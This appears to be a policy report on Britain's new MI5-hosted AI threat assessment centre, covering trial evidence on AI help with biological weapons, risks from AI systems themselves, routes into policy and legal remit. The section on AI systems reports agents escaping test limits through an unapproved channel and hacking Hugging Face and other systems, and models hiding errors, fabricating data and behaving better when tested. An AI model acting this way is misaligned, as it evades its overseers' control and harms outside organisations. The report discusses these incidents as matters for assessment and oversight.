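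The participants' behaviour helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including every AI model, probably because manual technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most design, which fits AISI's finding from the same year.

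The trial was in some ways easier than making a weapon, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials or keep their work secret, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they could not study in the evenings or ask friends for help. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies that would benefit from a reassuring result. This is a minor worry, because the researchers registered their main measure in advance and judged the samples blind.

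AISI reports more alarming results from its own laboratory studies. It says that novices could succeed at hard tasks with AI's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the one task where they could check, and keen participants may both consult the model more and work harder. AISI has not published the numbers or said how a group without AI performed. Until it does, the Active Site trial is the better public evidence.

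Two smaller trials add little evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US with no more than ten participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological attack on paper. Those who used an early version of the Beam model scored lower than those who used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was meant to show whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available, so even a clear result would not have shown how much more either model helps than the internet does.

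| Study | Setting | People | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | Questions, written instructions and computer-based design | Experts and non-experts for comparison | Unnamed, released by October 2025 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based tasks | 57 novices | Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Los Alamos pilot | Laboratory | Ten at most | OpenAI's o1 |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | 153 novices | Mainly Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 for the last two weeks |
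| Beam trial | Written plans | A small group | Beam and Kimi K3 |

No public laboratory trial seems to have used the leading models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best evidence on the most important part of the question is more than a year old.

### Whom AI helps most

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, told the Guardian after McCallum's speech that states and well-resourced groups were the more immediate concern. Constantin reported Lentzos's view that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" rather than replacing it. Know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain serious barriers.

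The Active Site trial supports half of this, because novices with an excellent adviser and a free laboratory still nearly always failed. But the trial included no experts, so it cannot show that experts gain more. Within its narrow range of participants, those with more biology experience did not benefit detectably more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic has also reported that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with its models than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. There appears to be no public trial that tests experts on laboratory work rather than planning.

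Trials cannot settle how great the threat from states is, because it depends partly on whether any government wants a biological weapon, which is for MI6 and GCHQ to investigate. A state can pay for laboratories and staff, so AI would mainly save it time, but it would also have to fear retaliation and the disease spreading to its own people.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, has focused on specialised tools. According to EconoTimes, he and his co-authors called in a 2024 paper for the US government to oversee the most concerning biological AI models and review them before release, much as it already controls some sensitive research. The trials gave people general chatbots and did not measure what specialised tools add, so they neither support nor undermine this proposal. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) makes a related case for building several layers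 of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. This is a reasonable argument about when to act, but AITAC should not treat it as evidence that an attack is likely.

A review before release would also achieve less if people could build the tools themselves. Righetti and colleagues warn that AI coding agents could help someone to modify or build a harmful biological tool, which would blur the line between raising the floor and raising the ceiling. Righetti is also a senior author of the Active Site trial, and evidently still has this concern despite the trial's modest result. One of AISI's October posts describes a test of whether coding agents can re-create such tools from limited information. The other post reports that removing dangerous data before training is an effective safeguard for protein models, but that further training may undo it.

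Zhang and colleagues expect more from novices, concluding that a growing number of people could obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. Their results support the claim about knowledge, but the laboratory trial shows why knowledge may not be enough. However, Hong and colleagues accept that more practised users might have done better, and warn against treating their result as a worst case. Some scientists are less worried than these researchers. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few consider existing safeguards sufficient.

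The public evidence currently best supports Lentzos's view, but it warrants no more than moderate confidence because the trials used older models. AITAC would do better to assess untrained individuals, trained individuals and states separately. Trained individuals with a grievance deserve particular attention because they already have some of the skill that the novices lacked, may have access to a laboratory through work, and do not fear retaliation as a state would.

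### What would change the assessment

Some observations should move an assessor's estimate a long way, and others that attract more headlines should hardly move it.

| Observation | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with a 2026 model clearly outperform an internet-only group in a laboratory | Up sharply | Hands-on skill has been the main barrier for them |
| A larger trial with 2026 models again finds no difference | Down for novices | The barrier has survived a year of progress |
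| Trained biologists gain a great deal from AI in a laboratory | Up for trained individuals and states | It would confirm that AI amplifies expertise |
| Reliable intelligence that a group is recruiting biologists | Up sharply | It shows intent and an attempt to obtain skill |
| A seized laptop shows that someone gave up after following AI advice | Up for intent, down for AI's usefulness | The person wanted to try, and the help was not enough |
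| An open-weight model matches the best closed ones in biology | Up | Users could remove its safeguards |
| More suppliers of genetic material check their customers | Down | Materials become harder to get. British guidance on such checks is still voluntary |
| A new model gets a record score on biology questions | Almost none | Models already beat experts at these |
| Another year passes without an attack | Almost none | A quiet year is likely even if the danger is growing |

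Of these, a trial with newer models would be the most useful that the government could simply commission, but it would have to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Giving participants more time, so that more of them finish, might be cheaper, but the models would be older by the time the results came out.

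## Assessing danger from AI systems themselves

According to Reuters, McCallum described the ways people misuse AI in his October speech and then presented the technology as a risk in itself. This second danger does not require a person to decide to do harm, unlike AI-assisted fraud, hacking or work on a biological weapon.

### What McCallum said in 2025 and 2026

McCallum (2025) had raised the subject a year earlier, near the end of *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, a speech mostly about terrorists and hostile states. He said MI5 needed to look ahead to the possible danger from AI systems that act on their own and "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and was on the whole a tech optimist, but that people would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be "thinking deeply" about what defending the country might require in the years ahead.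 He added that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

McCallum announced no unit or investigation, and the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* covered the passage in one sentence. LBC's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* reported that British spies had begun work on tackling the risk. This goes further than McCallum's phrase "thinking deeply", although he ended the passage with "We're on the case".

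In October 2026 he was blunter. Constantin reported him saying that human history had given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are", or one "capable of out-thinking us". He also said that the alignment problem deserved attention, including in MI5. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an advanced AI system act as people intend. It arises because developers train a model by rewarding answers that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the answers that score well may differ from the ones they wanted. For example, if graders give low marks to a model that admits a mistake, it may learn to hide its mistakes.

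The two speeches are consistent but differ in emphasis. In 2025 McCallum described a potential risk from systems that might never mean any harm. In 2026 he used the word "actor", which in security work normally refers to a person, group or state with its own aims.

No public statement appears to place this risk within AITAC's remit. The speeches show only that MI5 is interested in it. AITAC's announced task of separating real threats from bluster is broad enough to cover it, and AISI, which studies loss of control, supplies some of the experts. But press reports connect the centre mainly with misuse. Ronald and Paton Walsh mentioned its creation alongside McCallum's concern that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could become more capable with AI. Khanna reported that the intelligence agencies were working with AISI to stay ahead of people who want to misuse the technology. MPs on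 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also linked the speech to misuse, citing it in the opening chapter of *Guardrails for growth* (2026) for the interest that "rogue actors" take in AI. Ministers will probably ask AITAC about the risk even if its written remit leaves it out, because the incidents of 2026 have made the subject hard to avoid.

### The incidents of 2026

An assessor would probably start with a case from July. OpenAI was testing several AI agents and had set limits on what they could do. The agents communicated through a channel that nobody had approved, got past the limits and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, gave this account in her 4 September letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what the government thought the incident meant for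 AI safety in the UK, and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate.

Onwurah mentioned no damage to Hugging Face or loss to its users, but breaking into another organisation's computers is itself a harm. A break-in at Hugging Face is particularly serious because people all over the world download files from the platform, so an intruder who altered one could affect many of them. Nothing in the letter suggests that the agents altered any files.

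Anthropic has had similar trouble. In a December article on a Bloomberg report about planned European investigations, Reuters said both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The problem therefore extends beyond one company's models or one badly run test.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November that agents had also "accessed government systems" and bypassed safeguards, and that the incidents had damaged public trust in AI. In its summary, the committee did not say whose systems these were or whether anyone had told the agents to enter them. If someone had, the case would be ordinary misuse. Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reports that several incidents, including in Britain, had intensified the debate about AI, but it is similarly unclear whether people directed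 them. One of these may be the November attack on the work and pensions ministry, in which AI apparently assisted human attackers. An assessor would have to separate misuse from cases in which AI acted without instruction before counting either.

In September OpenAI also described six new incidents under a framework for reporting "misalignment", according to The Irish Times' *'You do not answer to corporations or governments'* (2026). Models hid errors, made up data and improvised ways to communicate. These less dramatic cases may teach an assessor more than the hack did, because a model can hide an error in almost any task, which gives researchers many more chances to study the behaviour.

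On 6 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more cases of models acting without permission, but none as severe as those already public, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (2026). A week later, on the day of McCallum's speech, an OpenAI representative giving evidence to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said of rogue AI, "I cannot assure the committee," and told MPs that more incidents might come to light.

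Both statements can be true, because Altman could rank only the incidents that OpenAI had already found. Agents that can act without permission can also do so without anyone noticing, so no company can promise that it has found its worst incident.

MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns before putting their evidence to the companies, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). One former OpenAI researcher said an Anthropic employee thought there was a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity, as Koopman reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (2026). AITAC should give this figure little weight because it is a second-hand account of one person's opinion, and events could not prove it right or wrong without a definition of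 "plotting" and a time period. The witnesses' knowledge of how their former employers ran tests would be much more useful.

The cause of the July incident is harder to establish than what happened. The problem may lie with the model, if the agents pursued the goal OpenAI gave them by a route their instructions ruled out, or if they picked up aims in training that nobody intended. It may lie with the test, if OpenAI set limits that were unclear or too easy to cross. Testers can easily make such mistakes, as AISI did when setting up its own test of OpenAI's models. Someone outside the company may also have interfered.

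Scientists can test these explanations by putting the same model back into the same situation a thousand times and changing one instruction at a time. If the agents stop breaking out once the limits are clear, the second explanation becomes much more likely. But OpenAI has the models and the logs, so outsiders need its help to run the test.

### Why intent is hard to apply to a model

A threat consists of capability and intent. In an AI system, capability is easier to assess because AISI can measure much of it directly. MI5 judges a person's intent from what they tell their friends, what they buy and what they have done before. A model can produce statements about its own aims, but training shaped those statements as it shaped everything else the model writes, so a statement that it wants to help people is not good evidence that it will. A model's behaviour may also change with the wording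 of a request, whereas a committed terrorist's intent does not depend on how an informant phrases a question.

The calculation used for the criminal gang, which multiplied intent by access and success, also fails for AI systems. An assessor who believes that a model cannot intend anything would have to enter zero for intent, which would make the result zero however capable the model was. The estimate for OpenAI's agents would therefore have been zero on the day before they hacked Hugging Face. Entering one instead would treat every copy of every model as hostile, including the copies that summarise people's emails.

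Assessors could use intent only as shorthand, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance". A chess player can predict that a computer will protect its queen by treating it as though it wants to win, without deciding whether it wants anything. An assessor could likewise treat an agent as trying to get past a restriction if it keeps finding new routes as engineers close the old ones. This would help in designing tests, but a minister might take the shorthand literally in a finished assessment.

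In 2025, McCallum said that AI may cause harm without meaning to. His remark suggests another approach, treating a model partly as a hazard. Governments plan for hazards such as floods and chemical leaks by estimating how often they happen and how much damage they could do.

### What an assessor could measure

AITAC has not said how it would assess a model that acts on its own. The table lists four questions that could replace "What does it intend?"

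| Question | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model act against its instructions? | Repeated tests and company records of real use | A model may behave better when it can tell that it is in a test |
| What can it reach? | The accounts, tools and networks open to it, and tests of whether it can get further | Agents can gain access that nobody gave them, as they did in July |
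| Would anyone notice and stop it? | Exercises in which staff try to catch a misbehaving agent | Real incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the records |
| How far could an incident spread? | The number of copies running, the links between them and the importance of the systems they can reach | Much depends on other organisations' defences |

An example with invented figures shows how the answers combine. Suppose one company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year and act against their instructions in one task in 100,000, or 100 cases a year. If the agents can reach an important system in 5% of those cases, five are dangerous. If the company's monitoring stops 80% of those five, one serious incident a year remains.

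If customers then give their agents wider access, so that 20% of the cases are dangerous instead of 5%, the expected number rises to four a year, even though the model has not changed. With terrorists, MI5 worries about a few people who have decided to attack, whereas the danger from agents can grow because many ordinary customers find them useful and trust them with more.

Rare misbehaviour is also very hard to rule out by testing. If a model behaves well in all of 300 test runs, an assessor can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time. A 1% rate would mean 100,000 cases over 10 million tasks. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, AISI would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, in conditions close to real use. Records from the companies would therefore be more useful than most laboratory tests. An assessor could not calculate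 a rate from OpenAI's six incidents in September without knowing how many tasks its models had completed. The incidents also do not show that OpenAI's models are worse than a rival's, since a company that discloses less may have looked less hard.

An average incident rate can also mislead, because copies of the same model share the same flaws. An unusual situation that makes one copy misbehave may affect thousands on the same day, so an average of one serious incident a year could mean nine quiet years followed by ten incidents in a week. In the July case, several agents communicated before they got out, which is another reason not to treat agents as independent.

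How far an incident spreads also depends on whether anyone can turn the model off. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said at the Doha Forum on 5 December that "released models cannot be recalled", according to Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026). This is true of open-weight models but not of those that run only on their developers' computers, so an assessor should rate the same misbehaviour as more dangerous in an open-weight model.

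### Whether MI5 is the right home for the question

There has been little public debate about whether a security service should assess this danger. The best reason to involve MI5 is that a person may be behind an incident that looks like an AI system acting alone. A hostile state that broke into a company through the company's AI agents would be happy for everyone to blame the model. AISI could study the logs, but MI5 and its partners might learn who was responsible from an intercepted message or an informant. Secret intelligence could also reveal an incident that a foreign company or government had hidden, which matters because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

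MI5 is also used to planning for adversaries who look for a way round each new defence, which engineers testing a bridge do not have to do. An AI agent that looks for gaps in its restrictions is more like a dishonest employee, whom organisations guard against by limiting what each person can reach and checking what they do. Those precautions do not depend on knowing anyone's motives, so they would carry over well to AI.

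McCallum also cited temperament as a qualification. Khanna quotes him as saying that he had spent 30 years "soberly assessing" threats and that neither he nor MI5 was easy to alarm. This should help with exaggerated claims. But officers learn to stay calm by seeing how thousands of reports about people turned out, and by McCallum's own account they have no such experience with AI systems. Being slow to alarm could be a disadvantage if the first clear warning looks like a technical fault.

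The first argument for AISI is its technical lead over MI5. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls it an internationally recognised centre of expertise in testing AI. Its scientists can judge whether a developer's explanation of an incident makes sense, and MI5 would have to borrow them to do the same. The intelligence agencies have some contact with developers, but this falls far short of being able to test a model. Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) quotes Metreweli as saying "we're with the labs", and Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reports that she, too, warned of a threat to human control.

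A security service might also mistake a safety engineering problem for a hostile actor. MI5's usual tools are surveillance, disruption and, with the police, arrest. None of these corrects a fault in training, and the threat of prison does not deter a model. Safety engineering works best when people report mistakes early and share the lessons, as airlines do after a near miss. MI5 keeps most of its work secret, and a company might hesitate to tell a security service about an embarrassing failure that it would discuss with AISI's scientists. Such hesitation matters in practice because AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, which, the committee points out, does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

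On balance, AISI should lead on how models behave, while MI5 should investigate whether people were behind an incident and judge what a hostile state could do with the same weakness. A joint centre could combine the two, so AITAC is a reasonable place for this work if AISI's scientists make the final judgement on technical causes. It would also need a rule for incidents with no human culprit, because a centre that looks for hostile actors might otherwise stop investigating when it found none, even though the next model could do the same thing.

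## How the assessments are meant to inform government policy

MI5 has confirmed little about what happens to an AITAC assessment once analysts finish it. McCallum announced that the centre would write all-source assessments, as Khanna reported, and his remark about "a single version of the truth" indicates that they are meant for government. JTAC and the usual way the British government handles intelligence are the best guides to how the assessments would then inform decisions.

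### From a finished paper to a decision

JTAC sends its papers directly to the officials and police who use them, and AITAC will probably do the same. A paper on AI-assisted fraud might go to the Home Office team responsible for policing and to Treasury officials who deal with the banks. These officials would usually write a submission for a minister rather than pass on the whole paper. A submission is a few pages setting out the problem, the options and a recommendation, and the intelligence might take up one paragraph of it. Officials need to keep any warning about weak evidence when they shorten the paper.

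Questions that involve several departments normally go to the Joint Intelligence Committee. Its members include the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the Chief of Defence Intelligence, and senior officials from departments such as the Foreign Office and the Treasury. Staff of the Joint Intelligence Organisation draft a paper, the members argue over its wording, and the committee issues a text they can all accept. If ministers wanted to know whether Russia would give a criminal gang advanced AI tools, the drafters could combine AITAC's technical analysis with MI6's reporting on Moscow.

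The committee does not decide policy. The National Security Council, which David Cameron created in 2010, makes the biggest decisions. The Prime Minister chairs it, and the senior ministers for foreign affairs, defence, home affairs and finance attend. Agency heads often attend too, so McCallum could present AITAC's view in person. A single minister or the NCSC would make narrower decisions, such as what to tell water companies.

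| Step | How firm it is for AITAC |
|---|---|
| Experts from AISI, the NCSC and the NCA help MI5 to write an all-source assessment | Confirmed by McCallum |
| Government receives it as a shared account | Confirmed in outline, but MI5 has not named the departments |
| The Director General of MI5 answers for the centre's work | Inferred from JTAC and JSTAT |
| Analysts send routine papers to officials without asking ministers to approve them | Inferred from JTAC |
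| The Joint Intelligence Committee draws on them for broader papers | Inferred from the committee's usual work |
| The National Security Council or a single minister decides | Inferred from how government takes other security decisions |

Evidence about AI can also reach ministers without going through MI5. Jade Leung has posts at both AISI and the Cabinet Office's AI Taskforce, so AISI's test results could reach the Cabinet Office in a day. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's statement to Parliament on 7 September, used AISI's results five weeks before McCallum announced AITAC. Ministers will be tempted to use this route in a crisis because it is quick. If they use it whenever they are in a hurry, they will share AITAC's account only on subjects that are not urgent.

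### Who else assesses AI risk

Several other parts of government assess some of the same dangers. When AISI took its present name, ministers told Parliament that it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security agencies, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The Home Office therefore had its own source of research on AI and crime well before MI5 opened its centre.

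The NCSC describes its assessment team as "the authoritative voice on the cyber threat to the UK" and says its judgements inform policy. Defence Intelligence, which has nearly 4,000 staff, also covers cyber attacks. Jones, who leads it, said in November that its role was to "find the signal in the noise", which is close to McCallum's description of AITAC. The Joint Intelligence Organisation can also write about AI.

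The former science department also had a central AI risk function, a team that tracked AI risks across government. Ministers do not appear to have said publicly what happened to this team when they broke up the department in July 2026. If it has closed, the government may have nobody responsible for keeping track of the harms that MI5 has no reason to assess, such as an unfair computer decision about someone's benefits.

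The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the emergencies the country might face. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case and estimate its likelihood and impact. In the 2023 edition, the government treated AI as a "chronic" risk, one that builds slowly and makes other problems worse, rather than giving it its own emergency scenario. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked about adding AI loss-of-control scenarios to the next edition, in a parliamentary question republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

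Such a scenario would fit the register's method fairly well, because the register also covers floods, which involve no intent either. But the 2023 edition estimated the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years and of accidents over five, so officials would have to choose one of these periods for a model that breaks its instructions without anyone telling it to.

What ministers heard about hacking in 2026 best illustrates the case for a shared account. Narayan's September statement cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. In November Jones spoke of an "exponential rise" in AI-driven cyber attacks. AISI was measuring what models can do, Jones was describing attacks, and the NCSC counts serious incidents, a measure of harm to victims. All three could be right, because criminals may be slow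 to use what a model can do and defenders may stop most of those who try. A minister who heard the three in separate meetings could easily conclude, wrongly, that the experts disagreed or that they had confirmed one another.

Departments also keep using old judgements. In April 2026 someone in Parliament asked the Home Office for its assessment of criminals' use of AI in cyber attacks. Jarvis's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2026), cited an NCSC judgement from May 2025. It also described AI models improving at a speed and scale "not thought possible a year ago", roughly when the NCSC made its judgement. At AISI's rate of doubling, the length of the tasks that models could complete would have more than quadrupled in those eleven months. One centre with a duty to keep one assessment current could prevent this, if officials know which version is the latest.

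### The state of AI legislation

The largest open decision is whether to pass a law on the most advanced models. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop them. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for these models, and listed ten gaps. For example, AISI has no legal right to see a model before release, companies have no general duty to report AI incidents, and the government lacks powers to stop a dangerous model from going on sale.

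Ministers have been inconsistent about whether they want such a law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading model in the country. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said this overstated the law, since a developer who copies material without permission usually risks a civil claim rather than a prosecution. Even an actual ban on training models in Britain would not apply to models trained elsewhere, such as in California.

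On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". But on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the best models if it passed a law on frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Reynolds also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

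Byrne is right about Parliament's powers, and Reynolds's point is about how the companies and Washington would respond. Events earlier in 2026 give Reynolds's worry some support. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing leading models, and that AISI had since resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Britain had no law requiring testing when the block came, so leaving testing voluntary does not secure access either. The European Union has passed a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, although it has a much larger market to bargain with.

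Without taking a side, AITAC could tell ministers how much worse its judgements would be, and which dangers it would probably miss, if AISI lost early access for six months. The Joint Intelligence Organisation is better placed to judge how likely the US government is to cut off access, because that is a question about a foreign government.

A smaller change in the law looks more likely. The government plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the effect would depend on which organisations the rules covered and how they defined an incident. She pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal took months to discover, and that organisations cannot report incidents they have not noticed.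 Adopting the reporting rules may be the most useful step ministers could take for AITAC, because it would supply the missing data on failures and near misses.

### Other decisions an assessment could affect

No law requires companies to let AISI test their models, so the government has to persuade them. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, asked companies to join the government in a "generational endeavour". AITAC could make such requests more specific. If MI5 found in its cases that terrorists mostly used cheap, older models, AISI would have reason to spend more time on those and less on the newest ones.

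The Home Secretary could ask the National Crime Agency to give AI-assisted fraud a higher priority, but the agency would have to take officers off other work, such as investigating drug trafficking. An estimate of how many more people lose money because of AI would justify this better than a count of fraud cases that involve AI.

The best use of spending on biological defence depends on who AI helps. The government's 2023 biological security strategy referred to about £1.5 billion a year across many programmes. If AI mainly helped untrained individuals, tighter checks on people who buy genetic material would be good value, because untrained individuals depend on ordinary suppliers. If it mainly helped states, these checks would matter less and the money would do more good in disease surveillance and vaccines.

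An agreed British view carries more weight in talks with allies than three departmental ones. The UK and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a rare joint statement on 22 June warning that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk within months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). AITAC could supply secret evidence for such statements. It could contribute less to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Burnham wants to use the presidency to pursue a global code on AI, and on 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). China and Russia are members of the G20, so British negotiators could not show secret papers there and would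 have to rely on evidence such as AISI's published tests.

Advice to businesses already changes quickly. AISI published its test of the two OpenAI models on 1 December, and in the same month the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The following example uses invented figures to show how a changed judgement could alter what a company should do, and what ministers should do about the company.

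A water company can pay £400,000 a year for staff to watch its network day and night. A successful attack would cost it £10 million, and the staff would stop six attacks in ten. If AITAC puts the chance of a successful attack without them at 5% a year, the expected saving is:

0.05 × 0.6 × £10 million = £300,000

This is less than the staff cost, so the company has no financial reason to hire them. AISI then tests a better model, and AITAC raises the chance to 15%. The expected saving rises to £900,000, and hiring them makes sense. The break-even point is a chance of about 6.7%, so a later rise from 15% to 30% would not change the decision, even though it would sound just as alarming.

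The minister also has to count the harm to the public. Suppose the attack would cost households and hospitals another £30 million, bringing the total harm to £40 million. The break-even point then falls to about 1.7%. At a 5% chance of attack, the country would gain £1.2 million a year from monitoring that the company has no reason to buy, so the minister would need to require it by law or help to pay for it. At 15%, the company would want it anyway, and advice might be enough. A higher threat can therefore weaken the case for requiring monitoring by law, as long as companies believe the assessment.

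Ministers need some idea of these break-even points before an assessment arrives, or they cannot tell whether a new figure should change their decisions. The first gap the committee lists is that the government has not defined acceptable harms or set thresholds for risk. The committee says the government must make these choices and answer to Parliament for them. AITAC can estimate the 5% or the 15%, but it has no authority to decide how much risk the country should accept.

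### The argument over a single version

A shared assessment saves time. If the Home Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence bring different estimates to a meeting, ministers may spend it arguing about the facts, and a department that dislikes a policy can always ask for more evidence. Technical experts are also in short supply. Narayan said in October that AISI has over a hundred, which is a lot for a government but not enough to give every department a good team of its own.

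The drawback of merging teams into one is that everyone may make the same mistake. Suppose three teams each have a 20% chance of missing a real threat. If they work independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time, while a single team of the same quality will miss it 20% of the time. Separate teams also raise more false alarms. If each has a 20% chance of raising one, a minister will hear at least one 49% of the time. In practice, three British teams would share many errors because they would all read the same AISI tests and company reports, so merging them does less harm than these figures suggest.

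Britain's worst experience with an agreed view was over Iraq. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". When the government published a dossier on those weapons in September, the committee took responsibility for it, and Prime Minister Tony Blair told the Commons that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". A few new reports had arrived since March, including an important one that MI6 later withdrew. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

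Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence in 2004. He found no deliberate distortion but did find a serious weakness in the dossier, which had not made the committee's warnings about the limits of its intelligence clear enough. The dossier had also claimed that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, without saying which kind. Butler thought that analysts, anxious not to repeat earlier underestimates of Iraq, had risked letting worst-case estimates "shorn of their caveats" become the accepted view.

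One of Butler's less famous findings is more relevant to AITAC. The head of the Defence Intelligence team that specialised in chemical and biological weapons thought the draft dossier was too certain. His superiors told him that a new MI6 report dealt with his doubts, but it was too secret for his team to read. Butler concluded that the specialists should have seen the report, which MI6 later withdrew. AITAC could repeat the mistake if an MI5 officer told an AISI scientist that an informant had settled a technical question but refused to show the scientist what the informant said.

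Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the war added in 2016 that neither the committee nor policy officials had ever examined whether Iraq might no longer have such weapons. Several foreign intelligence services also believed Iraq had them, so agreement among many experts did not prevent the mistake.

Most of the standards British analysts now follow, including the rule that they must tell customers about serious disagreements, were introduced after this failure. Butler also recommended that the committee's chair be someone senior enough to be beyond influence, probably in their last job, and that the government not make the committee responsible for such a document again. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation*, a handbook that prompts military planners to question their assumptions.

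These rules apply to officials, so they cannot stop a minister from leaving out "low confidence" in a television interview. A phrase like "a single version of the truth" makes that omission easier. The phrase would do less harm if the document everyone reads set out the disagreements on its first page.

One alternative is the American practice of printing intelligence agencies' disagreements in their joint estimates. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded that it saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. The bureau was right, but the government went to war anyway, so printing a dissent helps only if readers take notice of it.

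The US Commerce Department's counterpart to AISI, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce on national security testing with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the National Security Agency, whose work is similar to GCHQ's. Security specialists joined the testers in that taskforce, whereas AITAC brings testers into a security service. The American arrangement suits questions about what a particular model could do, but AITAC's should work better when MI5 already has a suspect and needs to know how AI could help that person.

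Few people have responded publicly to AITAC, and the only direct expert comment on the decision to create it is still Pandith's brief approval for the Council on Foreign Relations. No minister appears to have explained how they will use its work. A year earlier, Lord Hanson, then a Home Office minister, was asked about McCallum's first warning on autonomous AI and said that the government was "actively addressing these concerns", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed concerns intelligence assessment, but the committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public and company safety assessments differ. If AITAC judged a model dangerous and its developer disagreed, ministers would have no specific power to delay the release. Governments normally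 reply to select committees within two months, so ministers should have to address that gap by about mid-January 2027.

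## Legal remit, secrecy and oversight

Parliament passed no law to create AITAC. The centre is legally part of MI5 and can do only what the Security Service Act 1989 allows MI5 to do.

### What the Act allows

The Act gives MI5 three functions, which the Investigatory Powers Tribunal set out in *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), a case about bulk data collection. The main one is "the protection of national security", in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, foreign agents and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy. MI5 must also safeguard the country's economic well-being against "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands". Its third function, added in 1996, is to support the police and other law enforcement agencies against serious crime.

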